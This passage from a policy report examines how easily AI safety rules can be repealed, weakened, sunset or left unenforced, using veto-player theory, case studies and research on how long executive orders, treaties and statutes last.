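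Guidance is an agency's statement of how it interprets the law or plans to use its powers. The agency can usually withdraw guidance the same day it decides to, and a new president can tell the agency to do so.

### Repeal in Europe, in China and by companies

Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose repealing or amending an EU regulation such as the AI Act. The European Parliament and the Council, which is made up of ministers from the member states, can ask for a proposal but cannot force the Commission to make one. Both must approve the change, and in the Council at least 55 percent of the states, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population, must vote in favour. The process often takes more than a year, though the institutions can act within months when a deadline is near, as they did with the 2026 amendment of the AI Act. The EU's Court of Justice can annul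 an amendment that violates the EU treaties.

A Chinese departmental measure is an administrative rule issued by one or more national ministries or agencies. The issuing body can change it by a decision of its own leadership, normally after about 30 days of public comment. The State Council, China's cabinet, can also alter or cancel it. Chinese courts cannot overturn a repeal for poor reasoning, whereas the American Supreme Court did so with the repeal of the airbag rule.

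A company can drop a pledge whenever its management decides to. It may face angry customers or employees, and a regulator might accuse it of deceiving the public if it keeps advertising a promise it has stopped following. A statute can make a pledge somewhat firmer. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety plans they publish. They can still make material changes to those plans, but they must publish a justification.

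Governments also make nonbinding promises to each other. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2022) examined more than 3,000 nonbinding US agreements in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*. Traditionally, none of the domestic legal requirements for binding agreements applied to them. Congress has since added some transparency rules, but an administration can still abandon such an agreement without anyone's consent.

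| Form | Who must agree to undo it | Usual time | What a court can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| **US federal statute** | House, Senate (usually 60 votes) and president, or two-thirds of both chambers | Months to years | Almost nothing |
| **EU regulation** | Commission, Parliament and a qualified majority in the Council | Months to years | An amendment that violates the EU treaties |
| **US agency rule** | The agency; or both chambers and the president, if the rule is recent | A year or more; weeks if Congress cancels it | A repeal by the agency with faulty procedure or reasons |
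| **Chinese departmental measure** | The issuing ministries, or the State Council | Weeks to months | Almost nothing |
| **US executive order** | President | A day | Almost nothing |
| **US agency guidance** | The agency | A day | Very little |
| **Company pledge** | The company | A day | Very little, unless a contract or statute makes it binding |

American courts do more to protect an agency's rule from repeal than to protect a statute, which relies instead on the number of politicians who have to agree to repeal it.

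### Veto players

In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, the political scientist Tsebelis (1995) used the term "veto player" for a person or body whose agreement is needed to change policy. In his later book *Veto Players*, he argued that policy becomes more stable as the number of veto players rises or as their preferences move further apart.

The preferences of the institutions that must agree to a change can matter more than their number. Suppose a safety law has a strictness of 60 on a scale from 0 to 100. The president would like 10, the House 20 and the Senate 50, and each will accept any change that brings the law closer to what it wants. All three will accept anything between 40 and 60, so they can weaken the law as far as 40. If the Senate wanted 65 instead, it would reject any weakening, and the law would stay as it is.

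The House's veto makes no difference in either case, because the House's position lies between those of the president and the Senate. If both of them prefer a change to the existing law, the House will too. In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (2000), Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed". A perfectly disciplined party that held the House, the Senate and the presidency would count as a single veto player. American parties are less disciplined, so even in 1993 and 1994, when Democrats controlled all three, Tsebelis counts three veto players with close but not identical positions.

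A foreign ministry assessing an American safety statute should find out who would defend it. The statute may be safe for as long as the president or either chamber of Congress is committed to keeping it. If all three dislike it, it has little protection apart from the filibuster and the chance that they have other priorities.

The same reasoning suggests that joint Chinese measures are less secure than they look. Seven government bodies jointly issued China's 2023 measures on generative AI, so on paper a change might need all seven to agree. But all seven answer to the leadership of the Communist Party, so they would probably not block a repeal that the leadership wanted.

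Voting rules also change how many actors can block a change. Until the 1980s, ministers in the EU's Council customarily decided by unanimity, which gave every government a veto. The member states agreed to more majority voting in the Single European Act. Tsebelis notes that hundreds of laws followed and the EU completed its single market within five years. Repealing an EU regulation is hard, but no single member state can block it.

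### Limits on discretion

Veto players explain the American case well, but Britain is harder to explain. The governing party there usually controls Parliament, so it can pass a law to undo a court ruling it dislikes. Yet investors put large sums into British telecommunications after the government privatised the industry in the 1980s.

These investors faced much the same problem as a government that slows down its own AI developers in response to a rival's safety rule. A company that has laid telephone cables cannot take them back. The government can then win votes by forcing prices down, and the company will keep operating as long as it covers its running costs, so a company that foresees this will not invest.

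Levy and Spiller (1994), in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment*, compared how five countries dealt with this commitment problem in telecommunications: Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom. They found that many regulatory procedures worked well enough, as long as something restrained arbitrary administrative action. They in effect asked whether the regulator's discretion was limited, whether the regulatory system was hard to change, and whether an independent body enforced both constraints.

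Britain's telecommunications rules were better protected from change than the country's lack of veto players suggests. Spiller and Vogelsang (1994), in *Regulation, Institutions, and Commitment in the British Telecommunications Sector*, point out that British Telecom's licence set out how the regulator could control its prices, and that British courts had a strong tradition of upholding contracts. Changing the licence against the company's will involved several agencies. By custom, ministers also published their plans before making major changes and followed the regulator's recommendations. However, the Conservatives kept winning elections, so investors may have been confident partly because they expected the same party to stay in power.

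Many AI safety rules leave agencies too much discretion. A statute that tells an agency to require "appropriate" testing may be nearly impossible to repeal and still let the agency decide that very little testing is appropriate. Spiller and Tommasi (2004) explain in *The Institutions of Regulation* that politicians are more likely to accept rigid rules when they disagree sharply with each other and conditions change slowly. Chile's 1982 electricity law fixed the rate of return used to set prices at 10 percent, so the regulator could not lower it at the companies' expense. A statute could likewise fix a list of tests for AI models, but the tests might be obsolete within a year, which gives legislatures a reason to leave the choice to an agency.

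An alternative to fixed rules is to give discretion to a regulator that politicians cannot easily control. Levine, Stern and Trillas (2003), in *Independent Utility Regulators*, prefer this because a regulator can respond to new information. They want a statute to set the regulator's powers and funding, its leaders' terms of office, and the grounds for dismissing them. But they acknowledge a weakness in the theory, which assumes that a government unable to commit to a policy can commit to leaving the regulator alone. In 2025 President Trump dismissed members of several American commissions even though statutes allowed their removal only for specific causes.

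Enforcement may be the biggest difference between AI and telecommunications. British Telecom had a strong reason to sue if a government broke the terms of its licence, but an AI developer has no such reason to defend a safety rule that costs it money. Other people might want to sue, but American courts generally require them to show that the government's action has injured them personally, which is difficult when the harm is a slightly higher risk of a catastrophe.

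### Weakening a rule without repealing it

Governments that cannot change a policy by one route often try another. Tsebelis describes how President Mitterrand of France, a Socialist, refused to sign a right-wing government's decrees, so the government passed the same measures through Parliament as ordinary laws, which he could not veto. Opponents of a safety statute can likewise look for a route that needs fewer people to agree than repeal does.

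Governments can also make a rule ineffective without changing its text. In 1999 the water company Azurix paid almost $440 million for a concession in the Argentine province of Buenos Aires. According to the company, the provincial government then broke several written commitments, including one to adjust prices for inflation. Azurix gave up the concession within about two years, though the province had never formally taken it away. Spiller and Tommasi note that this kind of indirect expropriation has been more common in developing countries than outright seizure.

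Legislators can weaken an AI law without repealing it by postponing it. If its obligations begin two years after it passes, opponents have two years to seek a delay, and companies that have not started to comply have little invested in it. Postponement usually takes the same votes as repeal, but legislators who would never vote to abolish a safety law may agree that companies need more time. The EU's 2026 amendment delayed parts of the AI Act without abandoning the law. Removing a penalty can also weaken a law without repealing it. A few months after the Senate refused to repeal the Affordable Care Act, Congress reduced the penalty for people without health insurance to zero but left the requirement to have insurance in the statute.

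A legislature can also leave a law in place but stop funding the agency that carries it out. The Office of Technology Assessment advised Congress on new technologies until Congress cut off its money in 1995, without repealing the statute that created it. Repealing a law takes the agreement of the House, the Senate and the president. Funding an agency takes the same agreement, so one of the three can sometimes block the money for an agency that it could not abolish alone.

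An administration that opposes a law may decline to enforce it. The Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that courts should generally presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to take enforcement action. In 2024 Congress passed a law banning the video app TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. Three days later President Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it for 75 days, and he extended the pause several times. Companies that violate an unenforced law still take some risk, because a later administration could try to punish them for it.

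Outsiders can easily overlook definitions. A testing requirement for "frontier models" loses most of its effect if the definition changes so that only two models qualify. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it. The Commission can change this threshold itself, and the change takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within a few months. Usually, a change needs the agreement of both. The power is useful because computing gets cheaper, but a Commission could also use it to exempt most developers.

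Some laws depend on technical standards that do not exist yet. If a statute requires companies to test models for dangerous capabilities using an official method, and nobody finishes the method, companies don't know how to comply and regulators have trouble proving violations. The cause can be a government hostile to the law, but it can also be difficult science or a slow standards committee, so foreign observers should be careful about inferring a motive.

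These methods reduce the advantage of a statute over an order. Suppose that, in the ministry's example, unconcerned new governments that fail to repeal the statute hollow it out half the time. The chance that it survives with its obligations intact falls from 96 to 88 percent, so its advantage over the order shrinks from 16 percentage points to 8. If they always hollow it out, the advantage disappears.

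A legislature can make rules harder to hollow out by writing them to apply without further action by an agency. The Institute for Law & AI, for example, proposes a prohibition that would apply until Congress acted, with civil and criminal penalties for officials and suppliers who knowingly broke it. Deadlock in Congress would leave this prohibition in place, whereas it could leave an ordinary safety agency without money. But prosecutors, who work for the president, would still have to bring the cases.

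### Whether foreign governments notice

The procedure for undoing a rule affects the rule's value as a signal only if foreign governments take that procedure into account, and they may not. A leader who hears that the United States has adopted an AI safety rule may never ask whether it is a statute or an order. Others may understand the difference and not care, because they distrust all American promises or because they judge the country by what its companies build.

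The weaker part of this objection seems to be the claim that foreign governments don't know how easily a rule can be undone, since foreign ministries employ lawyers and embassies follow legislation closely. At the Paris climate conference in 2015, nearly 200 governments accepted a late change from "shall" to "should" in a sentence about rich countries' emissions targets. American negotiators had insisted on it because a binding target might have required the Senate's approval. Domestic opponents also have a reason to publicize a rule's weaknesses. While the Obama administration was negotiating over Iran's nuclear programme in 2015, 47 Republican senators wrote an open letter telling Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke an executive agreement "with the stroke of a pen."

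China has seen these procedures at work in the TikTok case. President Trump first tried to ban the app by executive order in 2020. Federal courts blocked the ban, and President Biden revoked the order in 2021. A 2024 statute targeting the app survived in court, but Trump then declined to enforce it. Chinese officials who followed the case saw that a statute was harder to defeat than an order, but that a president could still suspend its effect.

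It is less certain whether this knowledge changes decisions. Iran's foreign minister, Javad Zarif, dismissed the senators' letter and replied that a new president would still have obligations under international law. Iran concluded the agreement four months later, so its leaders evidently thought it worth having even though they knew the next president might abandon it.

Knowing the procedure for changing a rule is also less useful to foreign governments when few people can veto the change. An American analyst can easily find out that a Chinese ministry is allowed to rewrite its own measure within a couple of months. To predict whether it will, the analyst needs to know what the party's leaders want, and the formal procedure reveals very little about that.

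## Sunset and review clauses

A statute with a sunset clause lapses on a set date unless the legislature renews it, so repeal procedures don't protect it from expiring. Its supporters need the House, the Senate and the president to renew it, while its opponents can usually block renewal with only one of the three. A review clause requires someone to reassess the rule by a set date but leaves it in force, so opponents still need the votes to repeal it.

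Gersen (2007) points out in *Temporary Legislation* that the only formal difference between a temporary and a permanent law is what happens if nobody acts. He thinks this matters a great deal, because passing anything takes a lot of effort and blocking a repeal is almost certainly easier than passing a new law. Members of the first US Congress debated the same issue when they considered a sunset for a law on import duties. Some thought the sunset unnecessary because a later Congress could always repeal the law. Elbridge Gerry objected that the president or a single house could then block the repeal, and the supporters of the sunset won.

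### What renewal and lapse reveal

Suppose, in the ministry's example, that an American safety statute reaches its set date under a new government that is equally likely to be concerned or unconcerned about catastrophic AI risk. If the date is a sunset, a concerned government renews the statute 60 percent of the time, and an unconcerned one 10 percent of the time, perhaps as part of a larger bargain. If the date only triggers a review, a concerned government keeps the statute, and an unconcerned one has the votes to repeal it 20 percent of the time, as before.

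Of 100 such governments, 30 concerned and 5 unconcerned ones renew the statute under the sunset clause. Under the review clause, 50 concerned and 40 unconcerned governments leave it in place.

| | Sunset clause | Review clause |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance that the statute survives** | 35% | 90% |
| **Estimate of concern if it survives** | 86% | 56% |
| **Estimate of concern if it ends** | 31% | 0% |

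Survival is strong evidence under a sunset clause because someone has to work to renew the statute. Under a review clause, the statute stays in force unless someone works to remove it, so removal is the stronger evidence. But the sunset clause cuts the statute's chance of survival from 90 to 35 percent, which is a serious drawback if the ministry mainly wants to know how American developers will behave in a few years.

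Alexander Hamilton hoped that the constitutional two-year limit on army funding would provide this kind of evidence. He wrote that it would oblige legislators to declare their view of a standing army "by a formal vote in the face of their constituents." But a renewal shows what a government thinks only if a government with other views would have let the law lapse. Congress has funded the army for more than two centuries, and each vote reveals little. Congress also renews many expiring programmes as part of larger bills that it has to pass for other reasons. If unconcerned governments renewed the safety statute half the time because it came in such a bill, renewal would raise the ministry's estimate only to 55 percent.

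### A popular law that lapsed

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from antitrust and other liability when they share information about cyber threats, had a ten-year sunset. It expired at the end of September 2025, as a government shutdown began, and Congress revived it about six weeks later in the bill that reopened the government. By November 2026 it had lapsed twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). By then, another stopgap funding bill had extended it to 11 December 2026.

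The law had plenty of support throughout. The White House and industry both wanted a lasting renewal (The IT Nerd, *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*, 2026). Banks and utilities were among those asking Congress to extend the protections through 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). But Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, insisted that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

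Washington was still worried about cyberattacks when the law lapsed, so a foreign observer would have been wrong to read the lapses as a loss of concern. Observers could also learn little from the short extensions, because Congress passed them in bills that kept the government open. The law also gives companies something they want, whereas a safety duty that costs them money would probably have less support in Congress when it was due to expire.

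Other sunsets have revealed more about legislators' views. In 1994 Congress banned certain assault weapons for ten years, then let the ban lapse despite proposals to make it permanent. Many members opposed the ban, so the lapse reflected their views. The sunset in the USA PATRIOT Act, the surveillance law that followed the attacks of September 2001, led to an intense debate. Congress first extended the expiring provisions for three months, then renewed most of them in March 2006. An observer could learn more from that renewal than from one in a funding bill.

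### Waiting for the end date

A known end date may weaken the signal a law sends, because a rival can plan around that date. Suppose Washington adopts a testing law for seven years. Beijing knows that American developers may be free of the law in the eighth year, so it could keep its own research teams ready, or refuse to restrain its developers until Congress renewed the law. American companies could also plan for the law to expire, hiring temporary contractors for the tests instead of building a permanent team.

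A repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round is an extreme version of this problem. Each player gains by cheating in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. If a rule might be renewed, this reasoning is weaker, because nobody knows for sure which round is the last.

A law's end date matters less to a rival that needs the restraint to last only a few years. If Beijing expects to catch up within five years, a seven-year law may reassure it almost as much as a permanent one.

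A short sunset may even protect a rule until its expiry date. Gersen suggests that opponents have little reason to spend political resources on repealing a law in its second year if it will expire after its third. He expects less protection from a ten-year sunset, because interest groups will at first treat the law as permanent. But Congress passed the first federal bankruptcy law in 1800 for five years and repealed it after three. Still, an observer should generally expect a short-term rule to be fairly safe until its expiry date and at serious risk when that date arrives.

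*After the sunset*, an article on temporary legislation, argues that such laws can affect behaviour after they expire if compliance never depended on enforcement. An AI developer that had made safety testing routine might continue it after the rule requiring it lapsed. A foreign government could not count on this, because competition would give the developer a reason to stop.

### What governments accept if they have a way out

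The case for built-in limits starts from Sánchez-Cuenca's observation that commitments that are hard to abandon are also hard to adopt. A government that would reject a strict obligation if it were permanent might accept it for a few years.

Negotiators of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty debated in the 1960s how long it should last. *Networked Nonproliferation* recounts that Italy's representative, Roberto Caracciolo, warned against imprisoning future generations in an "iron corset" that they could not adjust. Italy proposed a fixed term that would renew automatically, except for states that gave six months' notice of leaving. The final treaty instead ran for 25 years from 1970, after which its members had to decide how long to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely.

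In *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, Koremenos (2001) models why states limit the duration of agreements, using the treaty as a case study. In the model, states don't know at first how an agreement will divide the gains between them, but they learn from experience. A limited term lets them renegotiate once they know more, so they risk less by signing. It becomes more attractive as uncertainty increases. Her later study, *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, found support for this in a random sample of agreements from four areas of international relations. The typical agreement in the sample for her book *The Continent of International Law* has a finite duration, so an end date is not in itself a sign of bad faith.

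The model assumes that states can learn how well the agreement is working. Koremenos notes that this is harder when outcomes vary for reasons unrelated to the agreement, which makes a limited term less valuable. This is a serious problem for rules meant to prevent catastrophe. If seven years pass without a disaster, the testing law may have worked, or the danger may have been small. At renewal, opponents will cite figures on delays and compliance spending, while supporters will have only the absence of a disaster to cite, unless the tests have uncovered something alarming.

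An agreement can also include an escape clause, which lets a government temporarily suspend its obligations without leaving. Rosendorff and Milner (2001) model such clauses in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*. In the model, two identical countries agree to keep tariffs low, but neither can predict how hard its own industries will push for protection in later years. Under this pressure, a government can resist, pay a penalty to suspend the agreement, or break it permanently.

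Suppose a government would lose 10 in future cooperation by breaking an agreement for good, and the penalty for suspending it is 6. The government will comply in a year when cheating is worth 4, and will suspend the agreement and accept the penalty when cheating is worth 8 or 20. With a penalty of 12, it would comply at 8 but leave for good at 20. With a penalty of 1, it would suspend the agreement so often that the agreement would achieve little. Rosendorff and Milner conclude that a moderate penalty makes agreements both easier to reach and more durable. A government that accepts the penalty also signals that it intends to comply later.

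Their evidence from trade mostly concerns how often governments use each kind of escape. Under GATT, the postwar trade agreement, the formal escape clause entitled injured exporters to compensation or retaliation, and governments invoked it only 150 times from 1950 to 1994. They used anti-dumping duties, which were cheaper for them, more than 2,000 times from 1970. These figures support the claim that governments use an escape less when it costs them more, but they don't show that escape clauses make agreements last.

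The model also assumes a partner that can retaliate, and a purely domestic safety rule has no formal partner. The statute itself would have to create the penalty, for example by making a president who suspends testing publish the reasons and pay for an independent review. Rosendorff and Milner note that arms control agreements have rarely contained escape clauses, which they attribute to weaker domestic pressure. AI safety rules restrain a commercial industry with much to lose, so trade agreements may be a better comparison.

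Gersen argues that temporary laws help legislators correct mistakes. Legislators who face a newly recognised risk know little about it and may overreact to a vivid recent event. A sunset clause makes them reconsider the law when they have better information and the fear has faded. This argument works only if the first decision was likely to be wrong, and Gersen warns that legislators may examine a law less carefully because it is temporary. Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, doubts that sunsets tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. In reply, Fagan and Faure (2011) argue in *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars in the Normative Evaluation* that her position is compelling for tax law but too broad as a general rule.

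A sunset clause makes a rule easier to accept even for governments that are not concerned about AI safety, so adopting the rule is weaker evidence of concern. To judge an American sunset, a foreign ministry would need to consider what Congress would have passed without it. If Congress would have passed an equally strict permanent law, the sunset weakens the signal. If it would have passed a much milder law or none, the temporary law may be the better signal. Renewing that law could be a better signal still, because legislators would by then know the law's drawbacks.

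### Safety duties and exemptions

The EU AI Act has review clauses but no general end date. Article 112, as adopted in 2024, requires the Commission to report on the whole law by "2 August 2029 and every four years thereafter" and to propose amendments where appropriate. The Commission must also report by 2 August 2028 on narrower questions, such as whether to add new areas of high-risk use, and must reconsider the list of prohibited practices every year. If the Commission misses a deadline, companies' obligations continue. Opponents can seek changes without waiting for these reviews, since the amendment that postponed parts of the Act came two years before the 2028 report was due.

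The Commission's power under the Act to change the computing threshold for general-purpose models lasts five years from 1 August 2024. It renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects, an arrangement similar to one Italy proposed for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China's 2023 measures on generative AI have "interim" in their title but no end date.

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced on 29 September 2025, would require developers of the largest AI systems to take part in a federal testing programme before releasing them. Violators would face penalties of at least $1 million a day. Under its sunset clause, the programme would end "7 years after the date of enactment of this Act, unless renewed by Congress." The duty to take part has no end date of its own, but it would have little effect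 without the programme.

The senators evidently meant the programme to lead to permanent federal oversight. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress a plan for that oversight, and then update it every year. But Congress could ignore the plan, in which case testing would stop.

Senator Ted Cruz's *SANDBOX Act*, a bill introduced on 10 September 2025, would put a sunset on exemptions from regulation. Companies could apply for two-year waivers, each renewable up to four times, from federal agency rules that impede their AI products. The programme would end 12 years after it began. The waived rules would apply again if nobody acted, so this sunset favours regulation.

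Two provisions would weaken this protection. The White House science office would have to renew a waiver unless circumstances had materially changed or the company had broken its agreement and failed to correct this. Each year the office would also send Congress a list of rules to repeal or amend, which Congress could vote on under a fast procedure. If Congress repealed a waived rule this way, a temporary exemption could become permanent before it expired.

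Exemptions from state law can have sunsets too. A draft of the Great American AI Act would have blocked state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but only for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

| Provision | Date | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviews of the EU AI Act** | 2 August 2028 and 2 August 2029, then every four years | Safety duties continue |
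| **Federal testing programme** | 7 years after enactment | Testing ends |
| **Waivers from agency rules** | 2 years each, with up to four renewals | The rules apply again |
| **Block on state AI laws** | 3 years | States can regulate development again |

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in July 2026. It grew out of the same draft and sets federal safety duties for frontier developers. Its section on state law blocks new state obligations on catastrophic risk and has no end date. If a later government neglected the federal duties, the states could not replace them with their own.

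The bill also shows that a review clause can favour one side. An official at the Commerce Department would have to review the thresholds for coverage at least every two years, but could only raise them. Developers are likely to need less computing power for the same capabilities as methods improve, so dangerous models could fall below the thresholds, and a review could not lower the thresholds to cover them again.

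The bill's emergency powers are a better example of how renewal can be evidence of commitment. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last at most 45 days and a final order 90. To renew a final order for up to another 90 days, the Secretary would have to make a new written finding based on current facts and publish the renewal, with redactions where necessary. Each renewal would show foreign governments that the United States was still willing to hold back one of its own developers. A lapse would be harder to interpret, because the Secretary would also have to lift an order once the danger had passed.

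## How long executive orders, statutes and agreements have lasted

The procedure for undoing a rule determines how easily a government could drop it, which is different from how often governments do so. Researchers have counted the American executive orders and international agreements that governments dropped, and executive orders last longer than their reputation suggests.

### Most executive orders survive

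Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, applied survival analysis to the executive orders that presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013. The method estimates an order's risk of revocation over time, and how that risk depends on the order itself and on the political climate. Thrower found support for the theory that an order is most likely to be revoked when a later president disagrees with the one who signed it.

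In *Executive Action that Lasts*, Lowande and Poznansky corrected these data and extended them to nearly 6,500 orders issued from 1937 to January 2021. About 74 percent of the orders were never revoked. The corrections affected the results less than the choice of statistical model did. Depending on the control variables, divided government could appear to protect orders, endanger them or make no difference. Disagreement between presidents was the most consistent predictor of whether an order was revoked.

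They therefore asked the simpler question of whether a president revoked an order during the next full presidential term. The average chance was 11 percent. It was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the opposing party, and about 3 points higher if the order was issued while one party held both Congress and the presidency.

Presidents used to leave most of their predecessor's orders in place, even when the predecessor came from the other party. *Between Two Fires*, a manuscript on how presidents alter executive orders, reports that George W. Bush revoked 25 of Clinton's orders in 2001, Obama revoked nine of Bush's in 2009, and Trump revoked eleven of Obama's in 2017. Clinton had signed 364 orders, Bush 291 and Obama 276, so the shares revoked were about 7, 3 and 4 percent.

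Presidents later altered half of the executive orders issued between 1949 and 2013. They amended 21 percent, revoked 31 percent and superseded 9 percent, with some orders counted in more than one group. Fewer than 1 percent of amendments came close to rewriting an order, so revocation is the main threat to an order's content.

An order can also remain formally in force without having any effect. In 1986 President Reagan revoked more than 360 orders at once, all of which the White House described as "obsolete or inactive." Until then, a count of surviving orders would have included them. Without those revocations, the share of orders that presidents have revoked would fall from about a quarter to about a fifth. In January 2009 President Obama ordered the prison at Guantánamo Bay closed within a year. When he left office eight years later, the order was still formally in force and the prison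 was still open.

### Effects that outlast the order

Lowande and Poznansky were mainly interested in orders whose effects a successor cannot easily reverse. They put an order in this group if it did at least one of three things:

- released property, personnel or information that the government could not get back
- moved or physically altered property
- assigned property or personnel to a specific purpose.

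An order that set aside land in Nevada for target practice qualifies. Orders that create task forces, ask for recommendations or delegate the president's powers to a cabinet secretary do not. The two researchers first classified 200 orders independently and agreed on 88.5 percent of them. They then classified 63 percent of all the orders with a program that searched titles for telltale phrases, and the rest by hand.

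About 41 percent of orders committed assets in one of these ways. Presidents revoked 21 percent of these orders and 30 percent of the others. Lowande and Poznansky's explanation is that a successor gains less by revoking an order if its effects will remain anyway.

An executive order issued in 2015 lasted only about two years, but its main effect was permanent. President Obama recalled certain military equipment, including tracked armored vehicles and grenade launchers, from local police forces, and the police returned it within six months. Storage was expensive, so the Defense Department scrapped most of it, and in Michigan the National Guard blew up old armored vehicles during target practice. When President Trump revoked the order in 2017, little was left to hand back.

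The gap between 21 and 30 percent is a rough measure of this effect. The orders that committed assets include sanctions and changes to federal pay, which a later president can easily reverse. These orders may also differ from the rest in other ways, although the gap remained when Lowande and Poznansky controlled for subject, length and press coverage.

Most modern executive orders are of the more fragile kind, those that commit no assets. Until the early 1950s a majority committed assets, but since the Reagan administration only about one in five has. Lowande and Poznansky think presidents have gradually run out of things to give away or set aside.

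An AI safety order could still commit assets, for example by paying for a testing centre or declassifying what the government knows about dangerous capabilities. A later government could not make the published information secret again, but it could leave the testing centre idle. Committed assets preserve some of what a government has already done for safety, but they do much less to ensure that the next government will require anything of developers.

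An order can also last because it creates supporters. Lowande and Poznansky treat this as a separate process, using offshore drilling to show the difference. If a president opens an area to oil companies, nobody can put back the oil they extract, and the companies will also fight to keep their leases. *Persistent unilateral action*, a formal model of how presidential action affects interest groups, suggests that groups too weak to get their way in Congress may need a sympathetic president to act first, and that this action can later soften the opposition. An order that required outside audits of AI models might create an auditing industry with a reason to defend the order. The industry would take time to develop, and an order signed late in a presidency might not allow enough time for that.

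### Treaties and executive agreements

The United States can make a binding agreement with another country through a treaty, which needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, or through an executive agreement, which doesn't need that consent and usually rests on authority that Congress gave the president in advance. Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* compares how long the two last, using 7,966 agreements from 1982 to 2012, of which only 5 percent were treaties. It treats an agreement as over when the State Department dropped it from its annual list of treaties in force.

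Nyarko estimated that a typical agreement made in 1982 had a 50 percent chance of ending by 2012 if it was an executive agreement and a 15 percent chance if it was a treaty. If the risk was constant, that is about 2.3 percent a year for the executive agreement and 0.5 percent for the treaty. At those rates, the executive agreement would have an 89 percent chance of lasting five years and the treaty a 97 percent chance. The difference is large over 30 years but modest over the few years that matter most to a government watching an AI rival.

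These figures are predictions from a statistical model. Only 20 percent of the agreements ended during the period, partly because many were recent. The "typical" agreement is one on defence that the Reagan administration made with Mexico, and only 1 percent of defence agreements were treaties, so the 15 percent figure describes a very rare kind of agreement. The general finding that treaties last longer is more robust, because it held when Nyarko controlled for the president, the subject, the partner country and the party balance in the Senate.

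Nyarko explains this with the signalling argument, which holds that presidents use treaties when they are serious because a treaty takes more political effort. If so, the difference in durability between treaties and executive agreements should be greatest when the president has little support in the Senate and a treaty is hardest to get. By Nyarko's estimates, a treaty's risk of ending was 73 percent lower than an executive agreement's when the president's support was weak and 69 percent lower when it was strong. The gap between these estimates is in the predicted direction but very small, and Nyarko calls this evidence preliminary. No president in the period had enough party support to pass a treaty without the other party's votes, so treaties were always hard to get.

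Two critics replied that how long an agreement lasts is a poor measure of commitment. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, objected that Nyarko had not accounted for how long the parties meant an agreement to last. For example, the United States and Taiwan made four agreements on surplus farm goods between 1956 and 1967, adjusting the products and quantities each time. Nyarko's data count such an agreement as a failure when it expires, even though the cooperation continues. In a sample of 76 agreements involving the United States, Koremenos found that executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to have a planned end date, which alone could explain much of the gap in how long the two last.

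Koremenos also argued that an agreement can last because it requires so little. The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 was temporary, but it committed the United States to help enforce export quotas despite its free-market principles. The convention against racial discrimination has no end date, and in her view it asked for a much smaller change in American conduct. A foreign government that used duration to gauge strictness would have been wrong about which treaty demanded more of the United States.

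Swaine (2019), in *Samsons or Methuselahs?*, noted that the State Department's list does not give the reason an agreement ended. Either country may have withdrawn, or the two may have replaced the agreement with a better one. Only American withdrawal is evidence that the United States is unreliable. The list also still includes agreements that a party has violated or that everyone has forgotten, which Swaine calls "zombie pacts."

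Swaine also objects that the president does not always choose the form of an agreement. The Senate insisted on a treaty for SALT II, an arms control agreement with the Soviet Union, and senators did so again for an arms reduction agreement with Russia in 2002. If the Senate compels a president to seek a treaty, the choice is weaker evidence of what the president wants.

These objections weaken Nyarko's claim about seriousness more than they weaken the finding that treaties stay in force longer. On end dates, Nyarko answers that distrust may itself be the reason for a short term, which is possible but hard to believe for agreements on surplus cotton. A better test would compare only agreements with no planned end date and count only American withdrawals.

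Because governments choose which form a commitment takes, an American official cannot use these figures to determine whether turning an order into a statute would make it last. Presidents may save the more demanding form for commitments that would have lasted anyway. This matters less to a foreign ministry judging American motives. If sincere governments tend to choose the more demanding form, the choice is evidence of sincerity even if the form itself adds nothing to durability.

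### Statutes that Congress and the EU revise

Statutes change often too. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, found that significant laws were less durable if they were passed under divided government or by a House and Senate that were far apart ideologically. Strong and unified coalitions were better able to protect their laws from later amendment.

This is roughly the reverse of the pattern for executive orders, which presidents revoke more often if they were issued under unified government. It also suggests that a law with support from both parties is not necessarily safe. A bipartisan AI safety law would have fewer opponents, but if it were a compromise, each side would have a reason to reopen it. Frequent amendment does not necessarily mean that a law has failed, however, because an amendment may strengthen it as well as weaken it.

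LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* describes a survival analysis of major repeals from 1877 to 2012. Repeal was most likely when the majority party was ideologically united and had recently come to power after a long time in the minority, as was true of the Republicans who took over Congress in 1995. In the model, a one-standard-deviation increase in unity roughly triples the chance of repeal for a party in that position, but makes no difference for one that has controlled both chambers for the past decade. Tax laws were among the most likely to be repealed, and Congress often repealed wartime laws soon after the war.

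An AI safety statute could resemble a wartime law if Congress passed it in response to an alarming incident and the alarm then faded. It might also last a long time before a majority in Congress was willing to repeal it. Congress passed the Glass-Steagall Act, which separated commercial from investment banking, in 1933 and repealed its main restrictions in 1999.

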